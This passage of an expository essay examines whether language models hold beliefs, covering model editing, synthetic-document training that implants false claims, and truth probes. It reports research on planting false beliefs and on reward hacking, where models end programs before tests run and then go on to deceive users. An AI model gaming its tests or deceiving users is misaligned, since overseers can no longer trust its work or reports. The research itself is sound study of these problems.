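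Retraining can also give a model something new that shows up in every later conversation. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models trained to believe that they were incapable became 7 to 16 percentage points more likely to answer "I don't know" on unrelated tasks, and 9 to 14 points more likely to give up after someone told them an answer was wrong. That the models acquired a belief is the researchers' interpretation, but the models did more than repeat the training text.

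### Does anything last between uses?

One objection is that a language model never has a lasting belief and only produces similar answers each time it is asked. When nobody is using the model, its weights are just numbers on a disk. When someone asks about kangaroos, it computes an answer, and when someone asks again, it computes an answer again.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch makes a related argument about conversations, which *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* quotes. He points out that "every step in your conversation is a separate processing event", perhaps one in Vancouver and the next in Virginia. He allows that each running copy of a model might reconstruct beliefs from the transcript, but he thinks this gives far too little continuity for a lasting conversational partner. He compares it to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, each of whom can read the full notes.

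A dispositionalist has a good reply in the case of the kangaroo fact. Salt stays soluble between the occasions when it dissolves. Similarly, the weights on the disk meet a condition that would make the model answer "marsupials" if someone ran it on the question, and they meet it today because they met it yesterday.

This reply does not imply that a pocket calculator has stored the product of 47 and 89 just because it answers 4,183 every time. The calculator uses a procedure that works for any two numbers, whereas no general procedure leads from grammar and arithmetic to what kangaroos are. If the training text had consistently called them rodents, the same architecture and training method would have produced a model that said so. Something specific to kangaroos must therefore persist in the weights, and "recomputing" the answer consists partly of retrieving it.

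A critic could object that only a running system can believe anything, since a sleeping person's brain stays active all night while a model's file on a disk does nothing. This difference may be a reason to deny that the file believes anything, but the state stored in it can still persist while the model isn't running.

The objection is stronger for what a model learns during a conversation. Two people may both think that a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, one after seeing 1 head in 2 tosses and the other after 20 in 40. For an ideal observer who starts with no preference and has seen *k* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

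$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

The estimated probability of heads is 0.5 in both cases. After one more head, it rises to 0.6 for the person who saw 2 tosses but only to about 0.51 for the one who saw 40. So two people can give the same answer even though new evidence would change one person's answer much more than the other's.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this firmness in nine open models. They gave each model 64 tosses, either as a full record or as a summary of the counts, then added new tosses and measured how far its estimate moved. An ideal observer would give either form the weight of 64 tosses. The models gave the full record the weight of 20 to 53 tosses, and the summary the weight of 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. But when a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the context, the models gave both forms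 the weight of 58 to 67 tosses.

Li and colleagues conclude that these models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and reread the text to work out how firm the answer should be. In another test, the researchers directly changed two models' activations so that the models gave the answer a record of tosses would have produced. This effect disappeared after sixteen new tosses, but not after an irrelevant passage of the same length.

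These results concern estimates about coins, and people also often misjudge how much evidence they have. But the results suggest that how readily a model will change its mind may depend on how the text happens to present the evidence. Readiness to change one's mind is a large part of what we expect a belief to determine. The weights and the text do last between Henry's messages, but together they may be less like a belief than the chatbot's correct answer suggests.

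### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers discuss whether a written note could be part of a believer's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about it too, remembers the address and walks there. Clark and Chalmers argue that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and that Otto believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

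Clark and Chalmers count the information in Otto's notebook among his beliefs because he always has the notebook with him, can find things in it easily, and trusts it without checking. They don't count everything a person could look up. They consider a further condition, that Otto wrote the information down because he had accepted it.

The obvious objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook, and doesn't believe that the museum is on 53rd Street until he reads it. Clark and Chalmers reply that one could equally say that Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. That would add a pointless step to explaining why she walks to 53rd Street, and they think the extra step is just as pointless for Otto.

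Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raise a different objection, that a thing can be closely connected to a thinking process without being part of it. They add that human memory has features a notebook lacks, such as better recall for the beginning and end of a list. Whether this difference matters depends on how much detail belongs in a belief's causal role. It gives us a reason to distinguish Otto from Inga if we want psychology to explain how people remember lists, but not if we only want to explain why both of them walked to 53rd Street.

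An agent's notes can meet most of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. The agent wrote the note about the refrigerator itself and may rely on the note without checking it. Access is less secure, because a search can miss the note and other people or programs may be able to change the file. A short note can also leave out the evidence behind a claim, and the coin experiments suggest that this will affect how the agent responds to new information.

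The objection that Otto has to read his notebook is harder to use against an agent. Everything Henry said reached the model as text, and the model has to read all of it again whenever the software rebuilds the cache. Anyone who says the notes aren't part of the believer because the model has to read them should exclude the rebuilt conversation for the same reason.

### Whose belief would it be?

If one of these states is a belief, something must have it. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that a chat window shows one name and one column of text, though several models, databases, safety filters and search tools may be behind it. It argues that anyone who infers a mental state from what a chatbot writes must specify what is supposed to be in that state.

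Chalmers gives the most detailed list of candidates in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He rejects the trained model because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts. He rejects the hardware because one conversation may use many machines and one machine may handle many conversations. A better candidate is a "virtual instance", which is one model running one conversation on whatever hardware is available. But some services switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers a "thread", a series of instances, each taking over its history from the one before.

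Chalmers attributes only "quasi-beliefs" to threads. A system quasi-believes a claim if one can interpret it, from its behaviour, as believing that claim. He admits that this condition is easy to satisfy, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has quasi-beliefs. His account therefore identifies what Henry is talking to but leaves open whether it believes anything.

Beckmann and Butlin think the mind changes when the model does. The new model has to compute its own vectors from the transcript, so it replaces all the old internal states at once. A plan like the one to write "rabbit" may be lost. Henry's sentence is less affected, since almost any competent model would read it the same way. For that information, the thread seems to be a good place to locate the lasting state.

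Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks even a thread is too long a unit. He expects that someone could alternate between two models at every token and still get a coherent reply, though he hasn't tried it. If so, he argues, no thread continues from one token to the next, and each token comes from its own combination of context and weights. But the text would last through the switching, so the coherence would still have a lasting cause.

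Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the trained model are weaker for the kangaroo fact. The weights don't change during a conversation, which is what we would expect if they hold a standing belief. And although a model is abstract, the copies on a company's servers are physical. If anything has the kangaroo belief, it seems natural to say that every running instance has it, because they all run on the same weights, while only one conversation has the belief about the refrigerator.

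Instances can also come to differ through their own reasoning. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then continued its reasoning along separate branches and compared the beliefs they inferred from each. They found that a model's beliefs changed meaningfully as it deliberated, so it can be useful to distinguish one instance's beliefs from the base model's.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. On this approach, we can't identify the believer before looking for its beliefs. Some cases also remain hard to count, such as copies that each keep a different part of the original's psychology.

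### Characters

A chatbot usually writes as a helpful assistant, but it can also write as a pirate or a detective. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest treating everything a chatbot says as role play. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object. If the player gives up and asks what it was, the chatbot names something that fits its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. So the system need not have chosen an object, even though the character it was playing said it had.

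This isn't always so, because in the rabbit experiment the model selected a word before writing it. What a character appears to have in mind may or may not correspond to a state in the system, and we can find out only by examining the particular case.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan argued that a simple question-answering system doesn't, strictly speaking, have beliefs, because it can't check what it says against the world. He thought it at least made sense to ask whether the whole dialogue system, as opposed to the bare model, had beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says the need for caution lessens as developers add cameras, robot arms and other ways of finding things out. He also suggests, in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), that a longer life and a persistent memory might narrow the gap between playing a character with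 needs and desires and really having them. Many agents can now search the web, run code and keep notes, so by his standard it has become more reasonable to talk about their beliefs.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, hold that the character itself can be the believer. They compare chatbots with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which one of two friends plays a queen. Crediting the queen with beliefs helps the players predict what she will do, but they could predict it just as well from the beliefs of the friend who plays her, so there is no need to count the queen as a separate mind. Keeling and Street think a chatbot is different because the model underneath has no unified psychology of its own that could explain the character's behavior in the same way.

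Keeling and Street also contrast a chatbot's character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways would have no reason to agree about what Wilson thinks, whereas two users can test their guesses about a chatbot against its replies. On this view, a character becomes a believer in conversation, and before that exists only as a possibility in the weights. The argument assumes interpretivism, as they acknowledge, so it won't persuade a representationalist.

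A character's beliefs can differ from the information in the system. Suppose Henry asks the chatbot to write as a detective who has no idea where Henry's car keys are. The detective searches the coat pockets and the hall table. The story works only because the model uses the information that the keys are in the refrigerator to keep him from looking there.

Beckmann and Butlin report that when a model convincingly portrays a historical figure, its internal representations of what is true stay largely intact, but that certain kinds of narrow training can produce a broadly "evil" character and change those representations more widely. They therefore consider the possibility that a mind consists of the mechanisms in a model that produce one stable character, wherever that character appears. If so, a user who lost a conversation could meet the same character again in a new one.

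But nothing Henry told the character in one conversation would be available in the other. Another user might tell it that the same car keys were in the garage, and a single mind would then hold conflicting beliefs at the same time. Beckmann and Butlin reply that such a mind would have separate branches with different experiences, and that conflicting beliefs on different branches are no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. But a person's earlier beliefs can affect her later ones, whereas one branch's beliefs can't affect another's unless the branches share a memory.

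## Changing one stored fact in a language model

No line in a model's weights corresponds to the kangaroo fact, so nobody can delete it as one deletes a line from an agent's notes. But researchers have developed methods of model editing, which change a trained network so that it treats one chosen statement differently. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden discrete code would seriously undermine their argument, so these methods test that argument in practice.

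Suppose an engineer wants to make a model believe that kangaroos are rodents. An edit that changes only the model's answer to "What kind of animal is a kangaroo?" fails, because a person who came to believe this would also say it in other words and draw conclusions from it. Such a person would stop thinking that the capybara is the world's largest rodent, since a red kangaroo is heavier, but would still believe that koalas are marsupials and that Paris is in France. An edit can therefore also fail by changing unrelated answers.

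In terms of partial states, a good edit changes the weights so that they satisfy the condition "treats kangaroos as rodents" instead of "treats kangaroos as marsupials". It also updates the conditions that depend on this one and preserves all the others. If the model's beliefs are functionally discrete, such an edit should exist.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known early method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, which is very small by current standards. Before editing anything, they looked for the activations that lead the model to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

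Causal tracing runs the model on this sentence three times. On the clean run, the researchers record all the activations. On the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model loses much of its information about the subject and will probably answer wrongly. The last run has the same noise, but the researchers reset one vector, at one layer and one position, to its value from the clean run. The effect of that vector is the probability it restores:

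$$\text{effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Resetting a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, restored 8.7 points. At that token, the largest average effect was 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers work as a lookup, taking in a vector that represents a subject, such as the Space Needle, and producing a vector that carries facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence.

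### Writing a new fact into the weights

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, changes one weight matrix *W* in the MLP of one middle layer. It treats the matrix as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME replaces *W* with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{\mathbf{v}_* - W\mathbf{k}_*}{(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{T}\,\mathbf{k}_*}.$$

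Here **k**\* is the key for the subject, which ROME gets by averaging the MLP's inner activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over texts with different openings. The value the memory should return is **v**\*. ROME finds it by optimisation, searching for a vector that makes the model output "Paris" without changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". The memory currently returns *W***k**\*, so the numerator is the error to correct. The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how keys overlap in ordinary use.

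Multiplying the new matrix by **k**\* gives exactly **v**\*, because the bottom of the fraction cancels. For any other key **k**, the output shifts by

$$\Lambda \times (C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{T}\mathbf{k},$$

and the role of *C* is to keep such shifts as small as possible over the keys the memory already serves. Applied to the earlier two-item memory with overlapping keys, the formula gives (0, 5), the correction that changed one value and left the other alone.

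Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. After each edit, they checked whether the new answer was more probable than the old one, both in the wording used for the edit and in paraphrases. They also checked neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer is true and should stay more probable.

| GPT-2 XL | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
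| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary further training | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Further training with small weight changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary training on the new statement also changed the model's answers about neighbouring subjects. Limiting the size of the weight changes protected those answers, but the edit then carried over less well to paraphrases. ROME did well on both neighbouring subjects and paraphrases. After an edit saying that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model wrote that he often collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. It still mistakenly described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit.

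But ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. A person who stopped believing that the Space Needle is in Seattle would complete both sentences differently. What ROME changes is therefore narrower than a belief as we usually understand it, and closer to an association from a name to a property.

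### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their account of where the model stores facts. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where tracing had found the strongest effects.

That agreement is between averages. Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), tested whether it also holds for individual facts. If it does, the best layer for editing a fact should be the one that tracing shows it depends on most, such as layer 5 for one fact and layer 15 for another. They found that tracing gave no useful guidance about which layer to edit, and that changing weights well away from where tracing seems to locate a fact can still override it.

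This can happen because each layer of a transformer adds its result to the residual stream. Suppose that early layers add 3 units in favour of "Seattle". If an engineer edits a later layer to add 8 units in favour of "Paris", the model will answer "Paris", even though the weights that produce the 3 units haven't changed. The engineer doesn't need to find the old fact to override it, so a successful edit to a layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there.

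### What else should change

A ROME edit can pass the paraphrase test and still leave the model's other answers inconsistent with the new fact. Roi Cohen, Eden Biran and colleagues built a test of about 5,000 edits to measure this in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). A model edited to identify Jack Depp as Johnny Depp's son, for instance, should also identify him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Editing methods that reliably changed the target fact often failed to change what followed from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best scores.

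So the model could draw the conclusion when the fact was in its context, but editing the fact into its weights did not make it available in the same way. This counts against treating a successful ROME edit as a change of belief, especially for a representationalist, who holds that a belief must be available for use in reasoning.

It can be hard to say what ought to follow, though. If kangaroos are rodents, do they still have pouches? One could conclude that they don't, or that some rodents do. Hase and another group of colleagues, in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), point out that this is the old philosophical problem of how to revise beliefs rationally, which nobody has solved in general. As a standard for testing edits, they propose an ideal Bayesian reasoner. When such a reasoner learns *p*, its new confidence in any other claim *q* is the confidence it already had in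 *q* on the supposition that *p*:

$$P_{\text{new}}(q) = P_{\text{old}}(q \mid p).$$

A zookeeper who has seen joeys climb into pouches would keep believing in the pouches and decide that rodents are more varied than she thought, while someone who had only inferred the pouches from the word "marsupial" would stop believing in them. Both would be revising their beliefs correctly, so the right outcome of an edit depends on everything else the believer thinks and how firmly. This is a moderate form of the holism that Corbí found in common sense. Editing a language model is harder still because it can write as many different characters, and it isn't obvious whose opinions an edit should change.

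### Training on documents about a false world

A more recent approach teaches a model a new claim much as it learned the old ones, by training it on text. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers write a description of a world in which a false claim is true. They have a language model produce thousands of news reports, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, and train the target model to predict them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a version of this procedure that their co-author Rowan Wang first developed, and studied how deeply the trained models held the claims.

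One of their false claims was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the actual figure is about 350°F). The description runs to several paragraphs and includes supporting reasons and consequences, so the researchers themselves decide much of what should follow from the claim. For a claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, for instance, the description could specify whether a year would still be the same length.

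They implanted 24 such claims, one at a time, in the model Llama 3.3 70B. Some claims were plausible, such as false reports of recent events, while others contradicted basic science. Each training run used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they broke each story into single-sentence edits and applied them with AlphaEdit, a later relative of ROME. They also tested prompting, with whichever of 20 persuasive prompts worked best for each claim.

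To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. They asked for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on the claim because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Prompted models and document-trained models mostly answered as if the claim were true, though both struggled with absurd claims in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often conveyed one aspect of a story without the rest, and giving it many more sentences to edit brought no consistent improvement. The scores cover only answers that clearly fitted one version or the other, because the grader, another language model, skipped the rest.

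The researchers challenged the models by telling them that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles, by asking them to find the error in a passage stating the claim, or by having a second model argue against them for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while document-trained models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a model built to reason before answering. This might show that the belief was firm, but Slocum and colleagues also suggest that current training may give models little practice in questioning what they take for granted.

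They also examined the models' activations with probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from activations. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts they replaced as false. Oddly, this also happened in prompted models, even though those models gave up the claims easily. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes, but that it is hard to tell whether the model's beliefs have changed or it is only playing along. They think training a model to behave in a certain way leaves the same uncertainty.

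A stricter test gave less favorable results. The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, trained probes to tell them apart, and always tested the probes on a topic left out of their training. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't show that the model disbelieved a claim, because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up a trace of that.

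### Beliefs held in some situations and not others

The model with the implanted false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage stating that law, it correctly said the law was false. There may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the model believed the law. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* concludes from similar experiments that language models have collections of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. Schwitzgebel would say something similar about many people, such as someone who is gradually forgetting a surname.

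How a model is trained on a claim also affects how widely it uses the claim. Slocum and colleagues compared training on varied documents with training on the same amount of text that only paraphrased the description. The two models did about equally well on direct questions, but the one trained on varied documents was much better at using the claim in other tasks. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report a similar gap from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Their models recalled an implanted fact when asked about it but often failed to use it in tasks where it mattered. For example, training on a document saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect how a model rewrote TypeScript code. Documents that discussed the regulators' views on TypeScript worked better.

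A person can also know something and fail to think of it at the right moment, as Clouseau may have done with the hotel. But if the fact affects a model's work only on tasks that closely resemble the training text, the model shows less of the pattern of behavior that a dispositionalist would call a belief.

Plausibility also mattered. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each claim before any training. On most measures, this accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well training instilled the claim. So even when a claim can be added on its own, what the model already holds strongly affects how easily it can be added.

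### Whether unrelated beliefs stay as they were

Training a model on documents can change its answers to questions unrelated to those documents. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a model was to complete "Is Harry Potter real or fictional? It is" with "real". For the chat model Qwen3-14B, the probability was 1% before training and averaged 55% after training on documents describing an AI system with a peculiar habit, such as promoting itself. For the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, the probability rose from 3% to 53%.

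Implanting ordinary false facts did less damage, but still a good deal. Across five such facts, the gap between the average probabilities for real and invented things shrank from 87 points to 67, and the model's score on a set of ability tests fell from 79 to 64. This is a serious failure by the standard set at the beginning, because someone who comes to believe a false story about a football match should not also become unsure whether wizards exist.

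The damage turned out to depend heavily on how the researchers made the change. Nutter and colleagues took the base model, meaning the version before any assistant training, trained it on the documents, recorded how its weights changed, and added that change to the finished assistant:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{assistant}} + \Delta.$$

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights and Δ for the change learned from the documents. Nutter and colleagues call this method grafting. The grafted models believed the false facts somewhat less strongly than models given ordinary document training, scoring 82 compared with 93, but their gap between real and invented things was 80 points and their ability score was 78. The weaker belief doesn't explain the size of the gap, because when the researchers stopped ordinary training at about the same strength of belief, the gap was only 60 points.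 In a separate experiment, they trained a base model on documents about an AI system that cared about animal welfare before training it as an assistant. That model accepted the documents' invented entities as real, but its belief in other invented things rose by only about 5 points compared with a control.

Grafting works because Δ has roughly its intended effect even when added to weights it was not trained with. Nutter and colleagues infer that what the model learns from the documents is "largely orthogonal" to what assistant training changes. "Orthogonal" comes from the geometry of the two-item memory, where changes at right angles don't interfere with each other.

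There is also direct evidence that a model taught one falsehood still treats others as false. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) translated models' activations into the words they favour and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared often when an ordinary model processed a false claim. In a model trained on documents about one false claim, they became rare for that claim but remained common for other false claims.

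*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes a different setting, in which models were trained on conversations with liberal or conservative views. Their opinions shifted less on questions further in meaning from the training topics, though their behaviour on a practical task still changed. This weakening with distance is roughly what one would expect if a change in one belief affected others through their meaning.

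### A belief that depends on the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger mainly wanted to avoid training a new model for every claim. They trained one model on documents about many false claims, placing each claim between special tags in front of its documents. They then put new claims between the tags and measured how often the model acted on a claim as if it were its own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model and 86% after training on 10,000 claims.

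When a user objected and cited reliable sources, this model gave up its claims more readily than models trained on a single claim did. The researchers also trained it further, rewarding it for not mentioning the tags, and they warn that this could have changed what it mentioned without changing how much it believed.

When there was no claim between the tags, the trained model answered as the original did. Its weights thus hold a lasting readiness to adopt whatever the tags contain, but a particular claim lasts only as long as the prompt. In a model trained on one claim, that claim stays in the weights from one conversation to the next. A user who asked both models a few simple questions might notice no difference, although only the second has a lasting state specific to that claim.

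### How a belief affects later learning

People's beliefs also shape what they learn from experience. A child who bluffs in a game will not conclude that she is a liar if she believes the game allows bluffing. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief would shape what a model learns in the same way.

Jose and Stastny studied reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this in training can start misbehaving in unrelated ways, such as deceiving users. Telling the model during training that such tricks are acceptable in this case greatly reduces this wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny put the same idea into about 56,000 synthetic documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged,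 and used the idea in related tasks.

When the model later learned to hack its tests, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a scale where higher means worse behaviour, its training runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55, while the other models' runs ended between 0.25 and 0.36. The documents had changed what the model said about reward hacking, but the old link between reward hacking and bad behaviour remained. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened that link.

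Forming a new link was easier. Another set of documents described test-hacking models as preferring to judge actions by their consequences. When a model was trained on these documents and then trained to hack, it reasoned more about consequences when it answered moral questions.

The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and whether reward hacking is acceptable is partly a question of values. Still, it reveals a part of a belief's causal role that the other tests don't cover. Slocum and colleagues' tests measure what a model does with a claim when it is tested, so they can't show whether the claim will influence the model's later learning as a belief would.

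### Why an editable fact need not have its own place

The evidence suggests that facts stored in a language model are fairly separable. Researchers can change what a model has stored about baking temperatures so that its answers about ovens and budgets change too, and a well-chosen method leaves most of its other answers alone. This is more separability than Ramsey and colleagues expected of a network with distributed storage. The spread to related answers also fits Egan's point that Henry never loses exactly one belief. Separability is weakest for claims that conflict with much of what the model has learned. Common sense gives us reason to expect this, since nobody could persuade an astronomer that gravity follows a different law without changing much else that she believes.

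None of this shows that the original fact was stored in weights of its own. A ROME edit generally makes slight changes to almost all of the roughly ten million weights in GPT-2 XL's matrix *W*, and the same weights help the model recall facts about many other subjects. The edit is specific because of the direction of the change, as in the two-item memory. The stored fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle can be a condition that all those weights satisfy together.

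An edit may even create a separate item where there was none before. Slocum and colleagues trained an adapter, a comparatively small set of extra numbers that the software adds to Llama's original weights, rather than retraining all of those weights. With enough training, even adapters of the simplest form, which change each matrix by one column multiplied by one row, could implant a belief. An engineer can remove the adapter and get back exactly the model she started with, including its original view about cakes. The false belief therefore has its own part of the system, but that is because of how the researchers added it. It isn't evidence of how the model had stored the true temperature.

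Failed edits are equally hard to interpret, because the fault may lie in the editing method rather than the model. Document training made the model treat Harry Potter as real, but grafting did much less damage with the same documents. Only a successful edit can settle whether a model can gain a belief cleanly, without side effects such as confusing fiction with fact.

Editing experiments bear mostly on cases like Henry's and much less on cases like Clouseau's. Rewriting one of Clouseau's beliefs would show what he could have concluded without it, but finding out which belief he actually used would require observing him while he was thinking.

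## Reading belief-like states from a model's activations

Researchers can observe a language model at work by training a probe on some of its activations. The probe predicts one thing about the text the model is processing, such as whether a statement is true, using only these activations and not the text itself.

To build a truth probe, researchers run the model on many statements that they have labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." For each one they save the residual stream at the last token, where attention can have gathered information from the whole sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a common type of linear probe. If **h** is the saved vector for a statement and **μ** is the average vector over all the training statements, the probe estimates the probability that the statement is true as

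$$p = \sigma\big(\mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts **w** until these probabilities are close to the labels, without changing the language model's own weights. Suppose there were only two activations and **w** were (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example. A statement whose activations were 1 and 2 above average would have a total of 2.2 and a probability of about 0.9, while one whose activations were 1 and 2 below average would have a probability of about 0.1. Researchers call **w** a truth direction because activations further along it get higher probabilities.

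If the probe sorts new statements correctly, the activations must contain information about truth, or about something that goes along with truth in those statements. But the model may not use this information. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare the probe to someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. She can forecast the market well by reversing what he tells her, but her forecasts aren't his beliefs, and he still buys shares based on what he believes.

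Truth probes are also limited because researchers have to give the model a statement before they can read its activations. Asking Clouseau whether the hotel is closed would make him think of the hotel, so his answer couldn't show whether he had thought of it before. A truth probe used this way can only show how a model treats a statement it is given.

### Four requirements for a belief-like state

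In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the readings should mostly be right on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. A state that is active whenever a sentence mentions an animal fails this requirement, because some of those sentences are false. The requirement still allows for false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein want researchers to start with easy questions, just as someone trying to interpret a stranger's language starts with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training, but reasonableness is harder to test, and true beliefs, rather than merely reasonable ones, would help explain why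 the model does its job well.

A coherent state has to respect logic and meaning. If "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets a high reading, so should "the dog is to the left of the cup". A state that marks both "penguins can fly" and "penguins cannot fly" as false is incoherent.

Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the state work across topics. If a high reading meant "true" for sentences about cities and "false" for sentences about numbers, the model would be keeping track of truth in some way, but nobody could tell what a high reading meant on a new topic. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for the investigators' convenience, and that what counts as uniform may change as the investigators' tools improve.

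The uncle's niece fails the requirement of use, which is that the model must draw on the state, in a way suited to a belief, when it decides what to write. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella out in the rain rather than a newspaper or an apple. A researcher then shifts its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" reads as false. If the model still recommends the umbrella for the same reason, the state probably wasn't functioning as a belief. This isn't quite conclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

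### Early probes and the word "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell relied on accuracy alone in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, including "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", and trained small neural networks, called probes, on the activations of a model called OPT 6.7B. They always trained on five subjects and tested on the sixth. The probes did well, which they could not have done just by learning facts about the training subjects.

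Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on LLaMA 30B, a larger model, and got similar results. They then noticed that the statements contained hardly any negations, and tested the probes on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

| Layer (of 60) | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after further training |
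|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

For the last column, the training data included the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies, but the probes still did little better than chance. The middle column is more informative because its score of 37% is below chance. The probes were systematically wrong, as they would be if they responded to whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together and mostly ignored the "not".

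Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues had tried to do without labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search or CCS, relies on coherence. It takes pairs consisting of a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻, and trains a probe to make two quantities small:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

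The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for everything, which the confidence loss is meant to prevent. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a confidence loss of 0.25, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of only 0.0001. CCS therefore always pushes its probes towards extreme outputs, so their probabilities don't show how confident the model is.

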